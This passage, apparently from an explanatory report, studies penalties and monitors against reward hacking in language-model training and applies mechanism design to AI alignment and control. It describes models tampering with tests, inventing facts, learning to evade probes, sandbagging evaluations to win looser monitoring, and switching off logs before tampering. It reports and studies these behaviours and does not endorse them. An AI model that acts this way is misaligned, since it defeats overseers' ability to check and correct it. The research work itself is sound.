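The experiments by Wong and colleagues fit this comparison. Screening was among the methods that gave the model the least information about the monitor, and more runs generally ended in hacking with such methods. Screening brought no benefit with judges. Its one advantage with probes was that the model did not learn to escape them, whereas it did under penalties. Some runs that used screening with probes still ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening with probes, which seems most useful when the designer wants to keep using the same probe after training, since a penalty might teach the model to escape it.

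They then combined their recommendations, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or a probe with screening. On the medical task, both combinations cut agreement with wrong diagnoses by more than 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the incentive to agree. On a task that rewarded biographies for detail, the model had learned to invent facts. The combination with the judge reduced such answers by 86.2 points, but the one with the probe reduced them by only 9.

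On the biography task, the penalty based on the best judge removed most of the hacking but recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The share of claims supported by a reference text was 0.49 for a model trained without the loophole, 0.11 with the loophole and no monitor, and 0.32 with the loophole and the best judge. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without affecting performance, though the judge on the medical task came close. They also mention *inoculation prompting*, in which the designer instructs the model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better without the instruction.

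### How far the results may carry

All the main training runs used small Qwen3 models, and other models may respond differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, in fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS models generalise hacking from one coding problem to others much more readily than Qwen3 models do. A penalty that works on Qwen3 might therefore leave more hacking in a GPT-OSS model, because each hack the monitor misses could affect more of the model's behaviour. But good conduct might also spread more readily, and nobody has reported the same training runs on both families.

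The effects may also reach beyond coding. Wong and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models became misaligned more broadly after learning to reward hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues had primed the models to hack, by means such as prompting or fine-tuning, so their result does not show how often this happens when a model finds a shortcut on its own. The result is still a reason to care about the last few percent of cheating, even on tasks where a fake pass does little harm. A designer should also test the finished model on other kinds of task, because tests on the training task would not reveal broader misalignment.

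### What to check while the model trains

The designer can sort a sample of attempts into shortcuts that pass, honest passes, honest failures and empty answers, then compare their average rewards after penalties. In the HackTrace runs at λ = 0.5, this comparison would have shown shortcuts averaging 0.56 and failures averaging −0.08, a clear warning that the penalty was too small. In the self-report runs at λ = 10, it would have shown honest passes averaging about −1.

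The designer has to make this comparison within each problem, because an average over all problems can hide the hard ones where cheating earns more reward than honest work. The comparison also has to include failed attempts, since a designer who compares only passes will conclude that honest work always earns more.

A monitor's accuracy on current samples can be much lower than it was in tests before training. The probe for the biography task detected 68 percent of invented-fact answers in its original data, but only about 30 percent of those produced during training. When Jiang and colleagues based the penalty on a simple text classifier, its AUC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. Across the eight runs they continued past step 120, cheating returned to 46 percent of passing attempts in training.

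The rate of false alarms also changes during training, so an early measurement can favour the wrong monitor. In the runs where some tests were wrong and λ = 10, the HackTrace monitor gave 2.6 percent of honest passes a suspicion score of at least 0.5 during the first 20 steps, compared with 0.2 percent for self-report. After step 60, the rate was 0.3 percent for HackTrace and 1.8 percent for self-report.

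To measure the detection rate, someone has to label a random sample of attempts, including those the monitor passed. The rarer cheating is, the more attempts they have to label. If the model cheats in 2 percent of attempts and the monitor catches 80 percent of those, only 4 attempts in 1,000 are missed cases, and a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 attempts to find 20 of them. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. In one set of HackTrace runs, with only 36 cheating solutions to test on, the 95 percent interval for the monitor's AUC ran from 0.79 to 1.00.

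A second judge used as an independent check can share the first one's weaknesses, even if its scores never enter the reward. In three runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in training, dropped by 30 to 34 percent on the same outputs.

A different kind of evidence is safer. For code, the designer can keep hidden tests, as Jiang and colleagues did, or close the loophole and run the trained model again, as Wong and colleagues did. With the loophole closed, the model trained against one judge solved 12.7 percent of problems, hardly more than before training, while the model trained against a stronger judge solved 19.4 percent. The two judges had performed similarly on a test before training.

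The check should count honest successes among all attempts as well as cheating among passes. By step 360, none of the self-report runs that collapsed at λ = 10 showed any cheating, because most of them submitted almost nothing. Hidden test results also need some interpretation, because honest code can fail the tests and a shortcut occasionally passes.

The check also becomes less independent if the designer uses it to choose between penalties. Among 20 runs with different values of λ, the one with the best hidden-test result may be ahead partly because of luck or a weakness in those tests. The designer can guard against this by choosing λ with one set of hidden problems and judging the final model on another.

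## What mechanism design adds when the model's preferences are unknown

The calculations so far assume that a model favours one output over another only because of its reward. But a model can have preferences that no score measures, such as a habit from earlier training of making tests pass by any means. If these preferences affect its behaviour, a designer who can't observe them doesn't know how large the penalty has to be.

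*Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for agents who know something the rule-maker doesn't. An auctioneer, for example, doesn't know what a painting is worth to each bidder, and so looks for rules under which it pays to bid honestly.

### Three conditions from economics

*Incentive compatibility* means that the behaviour the designer wants is also the agent's best choice. For the coding model, tampering must not leave it better off than complying. *Participation* means that the agent does at least as well under the rules as by staying out, so refusing the task must not be better for the model than an honest attempt. *Limited liability* sets a minimum for the agent's payoff. If the reward can't fall below zero, a penalty can remove at most what the session has earned.

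The first two conditions gave the lower and upper limits on λ, but a floor on the reward can make every penalty too weak to deter tampering. Suppose the reward can't fall below 0, and the monitor catches half of all tampering and never flags honest work. A caught session scores 0 at any λ of 1 or more, so tampering averages 0.5, compared with 0.4 for honest work. The designer then has to reward honesty with a credit. The credit must be more than 0.1 if only honest attempts can earn it, or more than 0.2 if every unflagged attempt earns it.

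A model can also have reason to quit partway through a task. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work in which the agent can stop at any time. An honest repair worth 0.4 at the start might be worth only 0.05 after several failed fixes. If the model still faces an expected penalty of 0.1 from false alarms, it does better by giving up.

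### A payoff that the designer doesn't set

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply these tools to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. Their paper is a preliminary work of theory, without experiments. The agent receives

$$u(a, \theta) + R(a),$$

where a is its action, θ is the state of the world, u is the agent's own payoff and R is the designer's reward. (In the general version, R can also depend on θ and on what the agent has reported about itself.)

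A penalty therefore has to outweigh any private gain as well as the reward gap. Let g be the agent's private payoff from tampering minus its private payoff from honest work, in units of reward. The net payoff condition becomes

$$\lambda\,(t - f) \;>\; \Delta + g.$$

With the monitor that flags 80 percent of tampering and 30 percent of honest work, a private gain g of 0.4 from tampering raises the threshold for λ from 1.2 to 2.0. If the model is averse to tampering, g is negative and a lower λ is enough. A designer who knows only that g lies between −0.4 and 0.4 can safely set λ just above 2.0. But at that λ the reward for honest work averages −0.2, so the model may refuse unless the designer adds a credit.

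The designer knows the private payoff exactly when training uses a KL penalty. Training then maximises the average of r(y) + β log π₀(y), plus a term that favours variety, so the starting model's log-probability multiplied by β serves as u. If the starting model tampers ten times for every honest attempt and β is 0.1, then g is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, and honest attempts outnumber tampering after training only if λ exceeds 1.66.

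Bergemann and colleagues impose no participation condition or reward floor, and they let the designer forbid an action by giving it a reward of minus infinity. One of their strongest results applies when there are several agents and each agent's beliefs about the others depend on its type. The designer can then bring about any behaviour the agents can carry out by scoring each agent's report against the others' reports. But the designer must be able to scale up these scores without limit, and most training setups cap or rescale rewards.

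### What a model can hide and what it can't fake

Before setting the rewards, the designer can try to find out what kind of model this is. Bergemann and colleagues use "report" for anything the designer can observe and act on beforehand, including evaluation scores, interviews, requests for approval and a record of past conduct. A model whose score affects its later treatment may have a reason to misreport.

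The *revelation principle* narrows the search for good rules. Suppose some complicated arrangement of tests and rewards leads each type of model to behave in a certain way. The designer could instead ask the model for its type and recommend what that type would have done under the arrangement, for the same rewards. By lying, the model would get only what it could already have had by imitating another type, which it chose not to do. So the designer can achieve whatever any arrangement achieves by using rules under which the model does best to report its type truthfully and follow the recommendation.

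Such rules have to deter *double deviations*, in which the model misreports and then disobeys. A coding model might deliberately do badly in an evaluation to get assigned to lightly monitored work, and then tamper there. Checking the two steps separately could miss this, much as checking single changes to the honest policy missed the model that switched off the log before tampering. The principle also guarantees only that honesty is *an* equilibrium. There may be others, and with several agents, one might involve collusion.

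The proof relies on an asymmetry in evaluations. A model that can solve a hard problem can fail it on purpose, but a model that can't solve it has no solution to show. More precisely, if one type of model can pass for a second, it can produce any evidence the second could.

A model can fake capability by editing the tests, which gives it the score of a better programmer. The asymmetry therefore holds only for evaluations the designer has already secured against shortcuts. It also doesn't apply to good intentions, since a badly aligned model may be able to give all the answers a well aligned one would.

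### When no reward can work

Rewards that depend only on the action cannot produce every behaviour. Bergemann and colleagues use a condition called *nested cyclical monotonicity* to identify which behaviours are ruled out. The inner part of the condition concerns what the agent learns after the rewards are set.

Suppose the coding model discovers, on reading a bug, whether it is easy or hard. The designer can't tell, and wants the model to repair easy bugs and pass hard ones to a person. The private payoffs, invented for the example, are:

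| | Repairs it | Passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 3 | 1 |
| Hard bug | 2 | 1 |

Without a bonus for passing bugs on, the model repairs every bug. With a bonus of 1.5, it gets 2.5 for passing on any bug, compared with 3 for repairing an easy one and 2 for repairing a hard one, so it repairs the easy bugs and passes on the hard ones. Any bonus between 1 and 2 would have the same effect.

If we exchange the two figures in the first column, the model gets 2 from repairing easy bugs and 3 from repairing hard ones. The bonus must be at least 2 for the model to give up hard bugs, but any bonus above 1 makes it give up easy ones too, so no bonus or penalty produces the behaviour the designer wants.

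The designer can find such cases by comparing the model's total private payoff under the plan with its total if the two actions were exchanged. In the first version, the plan gives 3 + 1 and the exchange gives 1 + 2, so the plan is feasible. In the second, the plan gives 2 + 1 and the exchange gives 1 + 3, so it is not feasible. The rewards don't affect the comparison because both arrangements contain the same two actions. With more than two situations, the plan has to pass this test for every cycle of exchanges.

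The outer part applies the same test to types. Suppose a strong model would gain 3 by working under the weak model's rules, while the weak model would lose 2 under the strong model's. If each can pass for the other, the designer can't keep both honest, because the strong model needs a bonus of at least 3 to admit its strength and the weak model would claim any bonus above 2. If the weak model would lose 4 instead, a bonus between 3 and 4 works. If the weak model can't pass the strong model's test, any bonus of 3 or more works. The test is "nested" because each gain or loss has to be calculated from the best action available to the model after it lies, which may not be the action the designer intended for the other type.

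### A charge for a known bias

Bergemann and colleagues use a simple setting for most of their examples, in which actions are numbers. The human wants the action a to match the state θ and loses (a − θ)² when it doesn't. The agent's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², where b is its *bias*, so left alone it picks θ + b.

For instance, let a be the hours of computing time that an agent spends on a task, and θ the number the task needs. An agent with a bias of 3 spends 13 hours on a 10-hour task. Now charge it 2b per hour. Its payoff becomes

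$$-(a-\theta-b)^2 - 2ba \;=\; -(a-\theta)^2 - 2b\theta - b^2.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on a, so the agent now picks θ. The designer doesn't need to know how many hours the task requires. If the charge uses an estimate b̂ instead of the true bias b, the agent picks θ + b − b̂, which differs from θ by the error in the estimate.

| Estimated bias | Charge per hour | Hours spent | Error |
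|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

Too large a penalty also does harm. An agent with no bias, penalised as if its bias were 3, would stop three hours early. If the bias is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the best single penalty is the one set for a bias of 3, which leaves an error of 2 in either direction. The human's average loss falls from 13 to 4, which is the variance of the bias. Reducing the loss further takes better information about the model, not a larger penalty.

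The designer also has to know how strongly the agent holds to its preferred action. If deviating from that action lowers the agent's payoff twice as much, so that its payoff is −2(a − θ − b)², the charge of 6 moves it only half as far, to θ + 1.5. For a real model, the designer would have to infer both b and the strength of the preference from the model's behaviour.

### Evaluations that decide what a model may do

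AI companies publish policies that tie a model's deployment to its results in capability evaluations. A model might respond by *sandbagging*, which means scoring below its ability on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did this when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or unlearning.

In their example, a model of capability c can take any action up to c, and the designer uses the model's score to cap the actions it may take. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the designer knew the capability c and the bias b, the best cap would be the lower of c and 1 − b, because a model with a larger bias overshoots more and needs a tighter cap. The models below are invented.

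| | Capability | Bias | Best cap if known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias rises with capability: weak model | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Bias rises with capability: strong model | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bias falls with capability: weak model | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Bias falls with capability: strong model | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If bias falls with capability, the strong model gains nothing by sandbagging, since a poor score would only tighten its cap. The weak model would benefit from the looser cap but can't pass the test for it. The designer therefore does as well as if the evaluation had revealed everything.

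If bias rises with capability, the strong model can fail the test to get a cap of 0.7 instead of 0.6. The designer can prevent this only by making the cap for a high score at least as loose as the cap for a low score. Bergemann and colleagues prove that one cap for every model is then as good as any caps based on scores, so the evaluation doesn't help the designer set the cap. With equal numbers of the two models in the table, the best common cap is 0.7.

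These results assume that every model observes the state perfectly, that the designer keeps to the announced caps, and that the designer knows how bias varies with capability. There is much disagreement about how it does. The results also assume that models receive no rewards for their scores, and relaxing this assumption changes the answer. A weak model can't fake a high score, so if the designer could offer a large enough reward for high scores, and the model's choices responded to it, the model would have no reason to sandbag, as the outer test for types implies.

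A related result covers models of equal capability and unknown bias, where every model can claim to be any other. Asking then achieves nothing, and within certain limits on the bias, the best cap is

$$\bar a^* = 1 - \sqrt{(\text{mean bias})^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

Uncertainty about the bias tightens the cap in the same way as known bias does. A bias known to be 0.3 calls for a cap of 0.7, and so does a bias that is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42, although its mean is only 0.24.

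### A weak monitor that sets the rewards

Designers increasingly want to use a weaker, more trusted model to supervise a stronger one. Bergemann and colleagues suppose that the weak model can read the strong model's bias, b, perhaps from the strong model's written reasoning, but doesn't know the state and can't do the task. The weak model also has its own bias, w.

If the weak model can choose any reward schedule, it penalises the strong model by 2(b − w) per unit. The strong model then picks θ + w, and the human's loss is w² regardless of the strong model's bias. The human could instead limit the weak model to choosing which actions to permit, or to either approving the strong model's work or replacing it with a fixed action. The table applies the paper's formulas to a weak model with a bias of 0.1.

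| What the weak model controls | Human's loss, strong model unbiased | Human's loss, strong model's bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | 0 | 0.090 |
| Set of permitted actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Any reward schedule | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Letting the weak model set rewards freely helps when the strong model is biased, but hurts when the strong model is unbiased, because the weak model then passes on its own bias. Suppose the strong model is either unbiased or has a bias of 0.3. Simple approval is best when the chance of bias is below about 9 percent, choosing permitted actions is best between about 9 and 12 percent, and free choice of rewards is best above that.

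The human can do better by writing a menu of schedules, one for each possible value of the bias b, and letting the weak model pick from it. Each schedule uses penalties to correct for that bias on actions between 0 and 1, forbids almost all other actions, and offers a carefully set reward for two extreme actions, say −0.8 and 1.8. If the weak model picks the schedule for the true bias, the strong model matches the state and avoids the extreme actions. Under any other schedule, the strong model sometimes does best by taking an extreme action, which the weak model dislikes far more than it likes getting the actions it prefers.

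With b = 0.3 and w = 0.1, the weak model prefers the strong model to end up at θ + 0.1, so it might try reporting a bias of 0.2. But under the schedule for that report, the strong model jumps to 1.8 whenever the state is above 0.9. Reporting 0.2 instead of the truth raises the weak model's expected loss from 0.010 to 0.056, so it reports the truth. The human only needs to know an upper limit on the size of w.

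The scheme depends on the weak model reading b without error. If it honestly mistakes 0.3 for 0.2, the strong model takes the extreme action in a tenth of cases. The human then loses 0.081 on average, compared with 0.010 under an ordinary charge based on the same mistake. The monitors in the HACKTRACE and LeetCode experiments made errors far too often for this scheme to work.

### Limited budgets and unmeasured work

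In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, a principal can only add bonuses to an agent's rewards, and the bonuses can't exceed a fixed total. The agent then picks whatever course is best for itself. In their first example, three of the courses matter:

| Course | Agent's reward | Principal's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's favourite | 8 | 2 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 |
| Principal's favourite | 6 | 5 |

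With a budget of 1, the principal can make the compromise as rewarding for the agent as its favourite, which raises her own reward from 2 to 3.5 provided the agent breaks ties in her favour. Getting the agent to choose her own favourite would take a budget of 2. She has to choose the target and the bonuses together, unlike in policy teaching with a fixed target. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard in general, because she may face many separate decisions with a budget that covers only some of them. For tasks whose states form a tree, they give an efficient algorithm that, if allowed to exceed the budget slightly, does at least as well as the best plan within the budget.

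The designer can give any amount of reward in training, but too many false alarms make honest work earn less than refusal. Suppose honest work earns 0.4 before penalties, refusal earns 0 and each of four shortcuts earns 1.0. Each shortcut has its own monitor, which catches it 80 percent of the time, wrongly flags 10 percent of honest work and ignores the other shortcuts. With three shortcuts to deter and the same penalty λ for each flag, λ has to be between 1.2 and 1.33. With all four, λ has to be above 1.5 to deter the shortcuts and below 1 to prevent refusal, so no common penalty works. The designer has to improve the monitors, raise the reward for honest work or remove at least one shortcut.

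In their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an agent divides its effort between several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. Weak incentives, or none, can then be the best choice.

Suppose the coding model divides ten units of effort between passing tests (x) and writing secure code (y). The model's existing preferences and the human's interests both assign this split a value of √x + √y. The designer has no way to measure security, so they add a reward of p√x for passing tests.

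| Reward weight p | Effort on tests | Effort on security | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |

The example makes weak incentives look good because the model already works well without any. A model that did nothing without a reward would need the reward for tests, and its security work would suffer.

Penalties can cause the same shift, as when a monitor covers edits to the test files but not early exits. More generally, Bergemann and colleagues state that no reward can depend on a feature of the action or the state that the evaluator cannot measure. They call reward design futile when the designer can measure neither the action nor the state.

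### Whether a model responds to reward as an agent does

All of this assumes that a model responds to reward roughly as a person responds to payment. Alex Turner disputes that in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. For the coding model, that would mean preferring to leave a bug unrepaired and get a high score than to repair it and get no score. Turner expects trained agents mostly won't be like this.

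Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. When a model is working on a bug, those computations are mostly about the bug, so the update can't strengthen reasoning about the score unless the model was already doing some. Selection for high reward also need not produce reward-seekers, because it selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who care about many other things.

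Turner later limited the claim to certain training methods, including PPO, the older algorithm in the driving experiments. He also conceded that he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. This is a serious gap, because a language model has read a great deal about scores and graders before its first reward, so it may already reason about the score in ways that training could strengthen. A forum post, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, relays the opposite view of Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments on the point.

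Reward hacking isn't conclusive evidence that a model is pursuing its score. A model that prints the expected test outputs may just have learned a habit of making tests pass.

The legal scholar Kolt (2025) raises a different doubt in *Governing AI Agents*. Employers and courts steer people with bonuses and fines, which work through self-interest. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents are self-interested, and he thinks the usual incentives may fail because these agents are built differently from humans. He doesn't conclude that they are loyal, since an agent can deceive its user or misuse confidential information without being self-interested.

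Bergemann and colleagues reply that their theory doesn't need a model to want anything. If a system's choices are coherent and stable, an economist can describe them *as if* they maximised some utility, and u is shorthand for that description. They cite one study in which GPT's choices often passed standard tests of consistency, and another in which models' choices became more coherent with scale. They expect commercial pressure to push systems further in this direction. They also point out that selection can produce strategic-looking behaviour without any understanding on the model's part, since training removes only the misconduct that the monitor catches.

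The reply is persuasive for a finished model whose choices have been stable across many situations, but weaker for a model in training. In mechanism design, the agent's preferences stay fixed while the designer changes the rules. A training reward changes the weights that produce the choices, so a private gain g measured before training may no longer be correct after a hundred steps.

If Turner is right, the net payoff comparison still predicts which outputs training favours, because it describes the algorithm and not the model's motives. But the penalty works only by changing the model's habits, and several habits may fit the same rewards. A model that lost reward for every edit to the tests while the log was running may have learned to leave tests alone always, or only when the log is running. Once λ is above the threshold, the designer therefore gains more from varying the training situations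 than from raising λ further.

If a model pursues reward, the penalty deters it only as long as it expects detection, so t in the condition is the model's own estimate of the detection rate. If that estimate falls to zero after deployment, the left side of the condition is no longer positive, and the designer has to keep monitoring or remove the option to tamper. Announcing a penalty would also affect such a model, whereas a trained habit doesn't depend on an announcement. Mohamadi and colleagues told models about the penalty for wrong answers, and the models barely changed how often they abstained, which is evidence against a strong response to stated penalties, at least in that setting.

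Kolt's doubt matters most after training, when a fine or threat addressed to a deployed agent may have no effect. He therefore looks to technical and legal infrastructure, including liability for the people and companies behind the agent. His doubt has little bearing on penalties in training, because the update changes the model whether or not the model has interests.

A designer who adopts the as-if description can test it. Suppose a finished model knows the stated penalty and the monitor's error rates, and tampers about half the time at λ = 1.6. If t − f = 0.5 and the reward gap is 0.6, its implied private gain is 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a better monitor (t − f = 0.8), a model with that gain should switch between tampering and complying at λ = 1. If it switches at a different penalty, or if rewording the prompt moves the switching point, the 0.2 doesn't reflect a stable preference,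 and the designer can't use it to set a penalty.
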